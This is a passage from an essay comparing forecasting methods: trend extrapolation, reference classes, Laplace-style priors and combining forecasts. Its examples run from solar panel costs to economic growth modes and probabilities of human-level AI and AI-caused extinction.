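Farmer and Lafond also made a real forecast, part of which can now be scored. A solar panel cost \$0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Extending the trend to 2030 gives a median price, in 2013 dollars, of

$$0.82\times e^{-0.10\times 17}\approx \$0.15$$

The 95% range is very wide, from about 2 cents to nearly \$1.20. The forecast gave about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

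The same calculation gives a median forecast of 30 cents per watt for 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual cost that year at \$260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or roughly 23 cents per watt in 2013 dollars. Panels were about a fifth cheaper than the median forecast. The price would reach 15 cents in 2030 if it fell by another 6% a year.

This is a good result, but the test was not demanding. Any price between about 15 and 62 cents would have been within one standard deviation, so the forecast would have looked acceptable even if solar had ended the decade much more expensive.

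### Energy models and experts

Other forecasts of solar costs did much worse. Climate policy relies heavily on integrated assessment models, which simulate the energy system and the economy together. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how quickly the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, or 23% over the decade, and every projection was below 6% a year. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade.

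Much of these models' error came from limits that modellers had set by judgement, so it is weaker evidence for trends over mechanisms than it first appears. The models describe how power plants, fuels and demand fit together, but many of them already used Wright's law for costs. Without limits, the law made solar so cheap that the models projected faster installation than seemed plausible, so modellers capped how fast it could spread and set floors below which its cost could not fall. Way and colleagues knew of no evidence for the floors, and actual costs repeatedly fell through them. The error is therefore little guide to what a well-tested theory of solar manufacturing would have predicted.

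The modelling teams also call their results projections of what would happen in a given scenario, not forecasts. Still, Way and colleagues report that a forecast made in 2010 with Wright's law came far closer to 2020 solar costs than any of the models' projections.

The models have since improved. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their forecasts for 2040 with around 570 scenarios from 13 models. For solar, 85% of the scenarios had costs above their median forecast, largely because modellers had started from out-of-date prices. With corrected starting prices, most of the scenarios agreed with the trend.

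Experts' forecasts have also been less accurate than extrapolated trends. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies with forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws. The actual cost fell within the extrapolated ranges much more often than within the experts' ranges. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the extrapolated medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Both methods underestimated progress in most cases.

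Six technologies over at most ten years is a small sample, especially since the same policies and markets affected all of them. Meng and colleagues warn against generalising from it. Rupert Way and Doyne Farmer, who develop trend methods, also co-wrote most of these comparisons. But the result fits other evidence on experts. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that actual costs and performance fall outside experts' ranges too often.

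One reason may be that people are bad at picturing exponential change. Armstrong (1986), in *Research on Forecasting*, asked 20 business students how thick a piece of paper would be if folded in half 40 times. Thirteen said less than a foot, and nobody said more than 2,000 miles. Paper a tenth of a millimetre thick would end up about 110,000 kilometres (68,000 miles) thick.

### Why wind may be different

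Extending the trend in a technology's total cost can give a different forecast from extending the trends in the costs of its parts. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of building a wind farm into the turbine and everything else, such as installation and permits. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs have not fallen in almost three decades of data. If both patterns continue, the turbine will make up a shrinking share of the total, and the total will level off. They expect wind power to cost about \$43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and to approach a floor of about \$35. A forecaster who extended the curve for total cost would eventually predict costs below that floor.

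For solar, both the panels and the other costs have fallen by about 12% a year, so splitting them makes little difference.

Farmer also co-wrote the 2022 paper that rejected cost floors. The floor for wind has better support than the earlier ones because it comes from data on installation costs. Baumgärtner and Farmer also tested it by leaving out recent data and checking that their forecasts matched it. The physical explanation they suggest is that turbines have grown larger and so harder to install, while solar panels have stayed about the same size.

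Extending the past behaviour of each part is still trend extrapolation. But it required knowing what the parts were and how they add up, and this small amount of structural knowledge changed the forecast.

### Simple and complex methods

Supporters of simple curves often cite the forecasting competitions that Spyros Makridakis has organised since 1982. Entrants get past values of many quantities, such as a company's sales, and try to predict later ones. The first competition compared 15 methods on 1,001 series. According to *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), fairly simple methods and averages of several methods did as well as sophisticated ones in the first three competitions, the third of which appeared in 2000.

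In his review of research up to 1984, Armstrong similarly found a negligible gain from sophisticated extrapolation, except that forecasters seemed to do better if they extended only part of a trend. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts give weak support for this exception, since progress more than about 11 years ahead tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied.

Later competitions had different results. In the fourth, in 2018, the winner combined a statistical method with machine learning and was nearly 10% more accurate than a benchmark that averaged simple methods. The six entries that used only machine learning did poorly. In the fifth, in 2020, entrants predicted Walmart's daily sales over 28 days, and the top entries used only machine learning.

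Citing the competitions as proof that simple methods win is therefore out of date. However, the later winners had far more data than most technology forecasters do. Walmart supplied 42,840 related series covering more than five years, along with prices and promotions, so a program could use the sales of one product to help predict another. A new technology may have 20 yearly figures, and a complicated formula can easily fit noise in so little data, as the combined law did in Nagy and colleagues' hindcasts.

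The competitions also have little bearing on the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky. They mostly compared different kinds of extrapolation, since a machine-learning method can be very complex without modeling what causes sales to rise. Armstrong did review causal models, and found that they added little to short-range forecasts but were effective for long-range ones. This supports Yudkowsky's side, since forecasts of unprecedented events often look many years ahead.

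### When a trend reaches a threshold

Yudkowsky could accept all this evidence and still object that cheaper solar panels are not an unprecedented event. Panels have become cheaper in most years for decades, so a forecaster has plenty of data on what they want to predict.

The best reply is that something new can happen when a steady trend crosses a threshold. Another 10% off the price of a panel is routine, but solar power can become cheaper than its main rival for the first time only once. Farmer and Lafond work through an imaginary case in which a rival costs a third as much as solar in 2013 and doesn't get any cheaper. Solar has to fall by a factor of three, which takes

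$$\frac{\ln 3}{0.10}\approx 11\text{ years}$$

Solar therefore has an even chance of being cheaper than its rival in 2024. The date when it becomes cheaper is very uncertain, though. If the rival's price never changes, the formula gives solar a 10% chance of being cheaper after five years and 78% after 20.

As with Fermi's pile, the trend alone doesn't show where the threshold is. If a forecaster's estimate of the threshold is wrong by a factor $F$, the forecast date shifts by $\ln F/|\mu|$ years. For solar panels, a twofold error shifts the date by seven years and a tenfold error by 23. For transistors, whose costs fell much faster, a tenfold error shifts it by less than five years. A rough estimate of the threshold may therefore be good enough when the trend is fast, but not when it is slow.

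Even a well-placed threshold can move, for example if a rival cuts its prices. Yudkowsky gave up his own forecast from Moore's law for a similar reason. Crossing the threshold must also be enough to cause the event. Solar power can be the cheapest source of electricity at noon and still not replace coal, because people need electricity at night and storage costs money.

A popular story about spaceflight seems to show how well trend extrapolation can work. According to the story, US Air Force analysts in the early 1950s plotted the top speeds of vehicles over time and found that the curve would reach orbital speed by about 1957. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October of that year. Orbital speed is an ideal threshold for such a forecast because the laws of motion fix it at about 28,000 km/h for a low orbit.

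Without the original chart, however, this is only an anecdote. Evaluating it would require knowing when the analysts drew the chart and which speeds they used, and it would help to know which of their other curves turned out wrong. The choice of speeds matters a great deal. The Wright brothers' aircraft flew at about 50 km/h in 1903, and Chuck Yeager reached about 2,600 km/h in a rocket plane in December 1953. At that growth rate, about 8% a year, aircraft would have reached orbital speed in the 1980s. To get 1957, the analysts would have needed to include missiles or draw a curve that became steeper over time. Sputnik also had nobody on board, and the first person orbited the Earth in 1961.

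In this example, the threshold is known exactly but the trend is uncertain. Forecasts of AI can have the opposite problem. The length of the tasks AI systems can complete, called their time horizon, has grown along a fairly steady curve, but anyone who extends that curve to predict an unprecedented event still has to explain why the event should happen at one task length and not another.

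## The case for comparing with similar past events

A forecaster without a theory or a useful curve can still ask what happened to other people in a similar position. Daniel Kahneman came across this method in 1976, while leading a team writing a high-school course on judgement and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. Kahneman and Lovallo used the story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) to explain the inside and outside views.

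After about a year of work, Kahneman asked everyone on the team to write down how long a complete draft would take. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done from the same stage. Fox, whose own estimate had been as hopeful as the rest, said that about 40% had given up. He couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten, and he rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but by then the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the textbook.

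Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and doesn't count it as evidence for the method. He also treats the record of similar cases as a starting point that a forecaster should adjust for what they know about the case at hand. Part of the team's mistake was to extrapolate from their pace on the first two chapters, which were easier than the rest and which they wrote when they were most enthusiastic.

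Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the same optimism in 37 university students who were close to finishing their theses. On average, the students expected to need 33.9 days but took 55.5, not counting four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third finished by the date they predicted, and fewer than half finished even by the date they gave assuming everything would go as badly as possible.

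They tested the remedy in another experiment, which gave 123 students a week or two to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Students who made predictions without any prompting finished 1.3 days later than they expected, on average. Asking students to recall past assignments before predicting made little difference. A third group also had to describe how they might end up finishing this assignment at their usual time, and their predictions were almost exactly right on average. This removed the optimism but didn't make individual forecasts more accurate, since they still missed by an average of 1.9 days in one direction or the other, compared with 1.8 for the unprompted group.

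The students remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, but they finished this task nearly four days before it. Forecasts copied directly from their remembered record would have been about two and a half days too late on average, a larger error than that of their optimistic forecasts.

Kahneman and Lovallo claimed that the outside view is much more likely than the inside view to be realistic when people apply both with equal skill. Hanson quoted this claim in his 2005 message about forecasts of technical change. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that past cases can correct a shared bias. This is still useful to anyone who suspects that forecasters of new technology share an optimistic bias.

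### Jumps in economic growth

Hanson (1998) used the history of the world economy as his own reference class. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* uses 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, going back two million years, and divides this history into periods, or modes, in which output doubled at a steady rate. For comparison, it adds an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains.

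| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | | 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times | more than 9.2 |

The doubling time for industry is much shorter than the roughly 15 years the economy actually took to double when Hanson was writing. In his preferred model, one mode can replace another gradually, and the shift from farming to industry was still under way.

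To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would be faster than industry by one of the same three factors. A doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing by the largest and smallest speed-ups gives

$$\frac{329}{246}\approx 1.3\text{ weeks}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{329}{144}\approx 2.3\text{ weeks}$$

The precision that Hanson called remarkable comes partly from his choice of model. He also fitted a simple sum of four exponentials, which matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. This second model splits industrialisation into two smaller jumps. If the next jump resembles one of those, the new doubling time could be one year or four years.

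The data are also thin. Hanson's source inferred output for most of history from population, because people lived near subsistence. Before 10,000 BC, the series relies on two population estimates. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* who had published a model of such data wrote that the data are so bad that fancy mathematics may add little to a verbal debate.

Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that world product would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted 22-fold, because it put the transition to industry 40 years too late. He concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than dates.

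By 1900, though, factories and railways were already in the data. A harder test is whether someone in 1700, knowing only the earlier modes, could have forecast industry. Applying the two earlier speed-ups to farming's doubling time gives a new doubling time of four to six years, close to Hanson's 6.3. But a forecaster who assumed that farming would last for as many doublings as hunting did would have predicted the new mode for around the year 3200, more than a thousand years too late.

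In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson gave the forecast in rounder numbers. He wrote that growth had become about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry, so another such jump would bring a doubling time of between a week and a month. However, dividing the 15-year doubling time he quotes by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks and three months. His shorter range fits a starting doubling time of about six years, as in his earlier model. Either way, the economy would grow more in a year than it now does in decades.

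He was less precise about timing. The economy had doubled nine times under hunting, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry, which made the next transition seem overdue. A comparison with the 16 doublings of animal brains gave a date of around 2075.

Hanson used economic theory to work out what could cause the jump, since the pattern doesn't show this. Farming, energy and transport each make up a small part of a rich economy, so even a huge improvement in one of them would add little to total output. Wages make up about two-thirds of income. He concluded that only something that could replace or greatly improve human labour would have a large enough effect, and that machines able to do most mental work would qualify. His forecast therefore uses a reference class to estimate the size of the change and a causal argument to identify its source.

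Hanson was not very confident in the forecast. He told Yudkowsky that a failure of the pattern would be "only one or two bits of surprise", which matches the probability of a quarter to a half that he gave to failure. In the abstract of a later version of his paper, Hanson (2000) wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. In 2008 he argued that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also foolish to ignore the few that exist.

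### Tested and untested abstractions

Yudkowsky described this kind of reasoning as surface analogy. Hanson rejected the label in "Abstraction, Not Analogy", one of the posts he and Yudkowsky collected. In his view, no feature is deep or superficial in itself, because any comparison ignores some details and keeps others, and the details worth keeping depend on the question. A hammer and a mask may have similar colours and textures, which matters to someone choosing decorations for a wall but not to someone working out how hard each would be to carry around.

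Hanson argued that concepts from the study of innovation and growth are suitable for analysing the arrival of machine minds, and that, in those terms, the earlier transitions are similar to it in the relevant ways. Yudkowsky preferred to describe history in terms of optimisation, meaning how powerfully a process searches for better designs. In his terms, the important precedents are the first self-copying molecule and the first human brains, and farming is a minor episode.

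Hanson's rule for choosing between such descriptions was to "test near, apply far". A company that doubts whether prediction markets work should try them on questions that will soon have answers, and compare the results with rival forecasts, before using them on the distant future. An astronomer who proposes a new kind of matter to fill the voids between galaxies should ask where on Earth someone could find or make it. New theories are easy to invent, so a forecaster studying something remote should rely on theories that have already worked on familiar things.

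Hanson regarded growth economics as a well-tested theory, so his position is very different from a simple preference for counting over theory. The theory behind Fermi's pile also passes his test, because the team had first tried it on small piles.

Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have used the rule to foresee human intelligence with only concepts that could have been tested before humans existed. Hanson granted that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. This is a large concession. His rule protects against bad theories, but sometimes no well-tested theory will cover what is about to happen, and a forecaster who follows the rule will miss it.

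Yudkowsky's answer was to look for regularity at a lower level. Nothing like the origin of life had happened before, but the atoms involved behaved like all other atoms. An observer who was capable enough could have modelled them and noticed that some patterns would start making copies of themselves. Yudkowsky admitted that he probably wouldn't have seen where this would lead.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about what counts as a tested theory. Hanson had built a growth model for an economy with machine workers, and Yudkowsky objected that it left out the possibility of minds that think faster than humans. He asked how many new assumptions one could add to an old theory before it became a new, untested one. Hanson said this was a matter of degree, and that confidence should fall as a theory moves further from the cases that supported it. He added that economists' simplest models treat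 labour as a single quantity, which already combines the number of workers with their speed. Yudkowsky thought this missed something important, because a hundred times as many researchers usually can't do what the original researchers could do in a hundred times as long.

That is a good objection to the model, and it also shows a limit of Hanson's rule. As with Moore's law, all the past data come from people who think at about the same speed, so decades of successful tests wouldn't reveal the problem.

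Hanson has kept to his view in a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, where he calls the use of poorly tested abstractions his main criticism of discussions about AI risk. He suggests checking abstractions against examples and against other abstractions that cover the same ground. One reader replied that respected scholars ran medicine before the twentieth century and got almost everything wrong. The reader argued that medicine and physics improved when people tied them to experiments and proofs, so what researchers have checked an idea against matters more than how many of them accept it. Growth economics has data, but very little about transitions between growth modes.

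### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky had raised a more basic difficulty in 2005, in reply to Hanson's message. He argued that an outside view needs data that are close to repeated draws from one unchanging process, and that no such data exist for the arrival of AI. Hanson answered that comparisons can be useful without meeting such a strict condition. As an example, he proposed collecting past predictions of events that the forecaster had called unprecedented, counting how many came true and how long they took, and then adjusting for other features of the predictions.

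Yudkowsky thought a forecaster can't choose a reference class the way Hanson had. Hanson came up with the class after hearing the question, when he already had a good idea of what it would contain. He could just as well have chosen all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had a ready-made list of the cases, so whoever compiled one would have to decide what belonged on it, and would tend to remember the successes or the failures depending on which answer they wanted. For Yudkowsky, taking an outside view meant looking up what happened the last dozen times somebody tried much the same thing.

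The timing can't be the whole problem, because Kahneman also asked about other curriculum teams only after his own team had made its forecasts. But he didn't know what Fox would say, and nobody in the room wanted the answer Fox gave. A forecaster can get similar protection by naming the reference class before looking up the outcomes. This is hard to do with the history of economic growth, since every economist already knows roughly how it went.

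In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky called arguing over which past events to compare with "reference class tennis". A LessWrong user called taw had grouped self-improving AI with beliefs that a new world is coming, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson compared it to the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would choose the origin of life and the start of human design. These comparisons imply, respectively, no change, much faster growth across the whole economy, and a break far larger than either farming or industry. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the class they chose.

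Hanson and Yudkowsky had already debated this in 2008. Hanson asked what odds it would have been reasonable to give Douglas Engelbart of taking over the world. Engelbart was a computing pioneer whose team built the mouse and an early form of hypertext. He planned to use each generation of tools to build better ones, much as a self-improving AI would. His team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Yudkowsky replied by asking how Engelbart's case differed from the two occasions when something did take over the world.

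Under Yudkowsky's test, a class is legitimate if the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. A student's next essay easily passes when compared with their earlier ones. Hanson's class of growth speed-ups may also pass, because it already includes cases as different as the growth of animal brains and the growth of industry. But a class that varied rules out little, and three speed-ups of similar size are not enough to show that the fourth will match them.

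Letting people reject a comparison because their case is different invites excuses. Yudkowsky raises this problem himself in the dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, where Plato asks whether every software manager will now claim that their project is as unlike other projects as a cat is unlike a human. The reply is that such managers are fools and nothing can be done about it. Buehler and colleagues found that people do make this kind of excuse. Students who finished a tutorial later than they had predicted gave more temporary and specific reasons than students who finished on time, which made the failure seem irrelevant to the next prediction.

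Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's suggestion that he was using the outside view to end the argument, saying he had spent a long time on Yudkowsky's case and had offered much more than a projection from three jumps. He saw inside and outside views as two ends of a scale. Towards the outside end, people use abstractions of widely known value and short chains of inference. Towards the inside end, they use longer chains. He suggested that each side should state what its abstractions leave out and how well they have worked for others. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson didn't usually try to close off discussion, but thought that he had done so in one post by treating any exception as an excuse.

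To get out of the game, Yudkowsky suggested listing the underlying events without the labels and asking how much we can learn from them about the new one. For Hanson's forecast, the list contains a few doubling times, some of them uncertain, and a rough regularity in their ratios. That is some evidence that another jump is possible, and perhaps that it would be large. But the forecast lacks the kind of support that Fox's figures and the student experiments had. Kokotajlo's complaint applies here, because the phrase "outside view" makes it easy to treat studies of homework as support for a claim about the next economic era.

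### Counting years without success

A forecaster can also treat each year of effort as a trial that failed. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect in such cases. Suppose the chance of success is the same every year but unknown, and that at the start every value $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After $n$ years of failure, the probability of failing for another $k$ years is

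$$\frac{\int_0^1(1-p)^{n+k}\,dp}{\int_0^1(1-p)^n\,dp}=\frac{n+1}{n+k+1}$$

The probability of at least one success in those $k$ years is therefore

$$\frac{k}{n+k+1}$$

AI research is often dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If success means building human-level AI, there had been 70 years of failure by 2026, and the rule gives a $10/81$ chance of success in the next ten years, or about 12%. But one could argue that the relevant effort began in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Then there were only 14 years of failure, and the chance rises to $10/25$, or 40%. Changing the starting date more than triples the answer, so the rule is less objective than it looks.

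The rule also gives silly results at the beginning. With no failures yet, the chance of success in the first year is 1/2, so researchers at Dartmouth should have thought they were as likely as not to build human-level AI by 1957. If they had counted months instead of years, the chance would have been 92%.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to fix this in a 2021 report on what he called semi-informative priors. A prior is the probability someone starts with before looking at more specific evidence. Davidson kept Laplace's way of learning from failure but replaced the starting assumption with an explicit estimate, $f$, of the chance of success in the first year. The chance of success within $k$ more years becomes

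$$\frac{k}{1/f+n+k-1}$$

Setting $f$ to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. To choose a better value, Davidson looked at several rough reference classes, including famous mathematical conjectures and ambitious technologies that a serious research field was trying to build. For AI research since 1956, he favoured about 1/300, with a plausible range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. The table applies the formula to the ten years after 2026.

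| First-year chance, $f$ | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

When the first-year chance is low, the starting date hardly matters, because a few decades of failure are only weak evidence against something that was unlikely in any one year. The answer depends mostly on $f$, and varying $f$ across Davidson's range changes it about sixfold when counting from 1956. People can still argue about which classes should set $f$, but they have to defend an explicit number. Someone who starts the count in 2012, for example, might reasonably want a higher value, since researchers by then had decades of work to build on.

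Davidson also tried counting trials by growth in research effort or computing power instead of by calendar time. This raised his estimates because both had been growing quickly. His overall estimate in 2021 was about 8% by 2036. None of these percentages is a current forecast. The method deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems have become, so it would produce the same estimate in 2026 regardless of what those systems could do.

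## The case for combining methods or giving no number

A forecaster can average Davidson's estimate with one from a fitted curve or a causal argument, since each leaves out different things. Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) proposed a method of this kind to get past the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky complained that forecasts from a reference class tend to be too specific. For example, he didn't think anyone should be able to predict that the next era of economic growth will have a doubling time of between a month and a year. Muehlhauser traced the problem to relying on a single class. He suggested making forecasts from several classes, weighting each by how relevant it seems, and adjusting the result for anything the forecaster knows about the case itself.

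His example is choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Someone might combine online reviews, a friend's advice and their own liking for Asian food, and settle on a Thai place. If they have just eaten miracle fruit, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, they should expect to enjoy the meal less, because all their evidence came from people who were tasting normally.

### Why averaging helps

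Suppose two forecasters estimate the year of some event, and each one's error has a standard deviation of ten years. If their errors are independent, one mistake often cancels part of the other, and the error of their average has a standard deviation of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{10^2+10^2}\approx 7.1\text{ years}$$

Now suppose they read the same papers and talk to the same people, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The figure becomes

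$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{10^2+10^2+2\times 0.8\times 10\times 10}\approx 9.5\text{ years}$$

The second forecaster adds very little. Even a thousand forecasters with the same correlation couldn't bring the error below about 8.9 years.

Methods can share errors, as people can. A fitted curve and a reference class both rely on the future resembling the past, so a change in the causes is likely to make both forecasts wrong. A causal argument may then be the only forecast with a different error, which is a good reason to include one.

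The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives some evidence on how much averaging helps. Its participants were 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The median forecast still didn't beat an algorithm that extended the current trend.

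### Choosing the weights

A plain average of two forecasters can be less accurate than the better one alone if the other is much worse. If one has a typical error of 10 years and the other 30, and the errors are independent, their average has a typical error of about 16 years. Giving the first nine times as much weight as the second reduces the error to about 9.5 years, but choosing those weights requires knowing how large each forecaster's errors usually are.

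Forecasting contests can show which forecasters are best. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared AI forecasting programs, or bots, with ten professionals on Metaculus, a forecasting website. A team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. Wilson could identify the best bots because their questions had known outcomes.

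Statisticians sometimes set the weights from data. In Bayesian model averaging, each model's weight is the probability that it is the one correct model. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post described a 2011 paper by Monteith and colleagues on why this often does worse than cruder methods. The weight concentrates on a single model, even when a mixture would predict better. Assigning weights to mixtures of models worked better in their tests. But this also requires past outcomes to learn from, and there are none for an unprecedented event.

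The weights are then a matter of judgement, and they can determine the answer. If Hanson gives a sudden AI takeover 1% and Yudkowsky gives it 10%, an observer who trusts Hanson nine times as much as Yudkowsky gets 1.9%, and one with the reverse weights gets 9.1%. People who disagree about which reference class to use can easily end up disagreeing about the weights instead.

The combined forecast also depends on the type of average used. The ordinary average of 1% and one in a million is about 0.5%, but the geometric average is 0.01%, which is 100 times smaller than the first and 100 times larger than the second. Combining methods is still a sensible precaution against relying entirely on one that turns out to be wrong, but it adds no evidence beyond what went into the individual methods.

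### The argument for giving no number

Some people conclude that forecasters should not put a precise probability on such events at all, or at least that governments should not rely on one. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, made this case about human extinction caused by AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. A government that imposes costs on people because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to them.
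2. The justification can come from a reference class, from a theory, or from the record of the forecaster who gave the number.
3. For extinction from AI, all three are missing.
4. Governments should therefore not base policy on these probabilities.

To support the first step, they ask whether anyone would take them seriously if they gave an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. A number has no authority of its own, and people would want to see the evidence.

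Narayanan and Kapoor accept that events are unique only to a degree. Tetlock had argued that a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015 but could still count as a failed negotiation or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these cases about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That is probably too strong, but it is hard to see how anyone could get a percentage from them.

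A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of cases. Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to wipe out humanity, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would darken the sky and ruin harvests. As with Fermi's pile, they get the trend from a fitted curve and the threshold from physics. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how governments behave, and no comparable theory exists for either.

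That leaves the forecasters' own judgement. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past scores can't show who is right, partly because overstating rare risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would have the better Brier score.

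This figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the tiny difference between them. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels, and about 80,000 questions are enough. If every question is about an event with a true chance below 1%, about 800 are enough. A cruder check is to count how many of the events happen. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and those forecasts are right, about three should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. A forecaster's record can therefore show that they exaggerate small risks, but only for kinds of event that people can ask about hundreds of times.

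Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. A forecaster who gives equal weight to 1% and one in a million gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is near the top of the range. But the fair price of a bet on the event is also 0.5% of the payout, so anyone making a decision should want that figure too.

### Knight and Keynes

Economists were making similar arguments a century ago. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. A gambler can calculate the chance of rolling a six from the shape of the die. An insurer can't calculate the chance of a house fire that way, but can work it out from records of past fires. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because the situation is too unusual to group with others, and has to make what Knight called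 an estimate.

Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. The difference mattered to him because firms can turn a measurable risk into an ordinary cost. Champagne makers know roughly what share of their bottles will burst, so they include the loss in the price. He thought profit came from bearing uncertainty that nobody could insure against.

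Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, listed things for which there was no scientific basis for calculating a probability, including a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention. "We simply do not know," he wrote. He added that people have to act anyway, and so behave as if they had done the calculation.

Later forecasters have gone beyond the limits both men set. Knight found it hard to imagine a manufacturer relying on the success rate of other factory extensions, but Kahneman later recommended something close to this. Farmer and Lafond calculated probabilities for the price of solar panels 17 years ahead, although their range was very wide. Whether an uncertainty can be measured depends on the available data and methods, so a refusal that was reasonable in 1937 may not be reasonable now.

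Neither Knight nor Keynes thought of uncertainty as all or nothing. Knight wrote that nothing in experience is absolutely unique. According to Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, Keynes thought that uncertainty came in degrees and that several strands of reasoning could together justify a belief. Muehlhauser's method is similar in some ways, but it can produce a number.

Other theorists rejected the distinction. Bruno de Finetti, Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage held that probability is a degree of belief. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* explains that the distinction then disappears, because a person can name a price for a bet on any event. The economist Milton Friedman, in a passage that Mises Wire quotes, called the distinction invalid because we can treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a probability. That answers the claim that such numbers can't exist, but Narayanan and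 Kapoor object that nobody has good grounds for choosing one number over another.

### Deciding without a number

The usual reply to them is that someone still has to decide. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, points out that every decision contains an implicit forecast. Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and would certainly prevent a disaster costing £1 billion. On expected cost alone, it is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 0.1%. A government that declines to buy it acts as though the chance is lower, even if no official has written down a figure.

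But the government only needs to know which side of 0.1% the chance is on. Every estimate in the middle half of those the AI experts gave, from 0.25% to 12%, leads to the same choice. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies like this, which make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Their advice is less useful if the precaution costs £10 million. The threshold is then 1%, so the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the experts' median of 3% lead to opposite choices.

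They also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of this if forecasts are so unreliable, and whether good policies should also help if the risk is high. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That political principle is defensible, but it doesn't depend on how likely extinction is, so someone could accept it and still think the danger is large.

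Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument when the possible loss is enormous. If extinction counts as billions of times worse than an ordinary disaster, even a one-in-a-million chance of it can justify almost any measure to prevent it. The decision then depends on telling tiny probabilities apart, and nobody has shown that they can do this for AI.

Another reader argued that a single probability of extinction from AI doesn't show how much any particular policy would help. Scientists can work out the chance of an asteroid strike if nobody intervenes, and then how much a deflection programme would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product.

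### How far forecasting skill carries over

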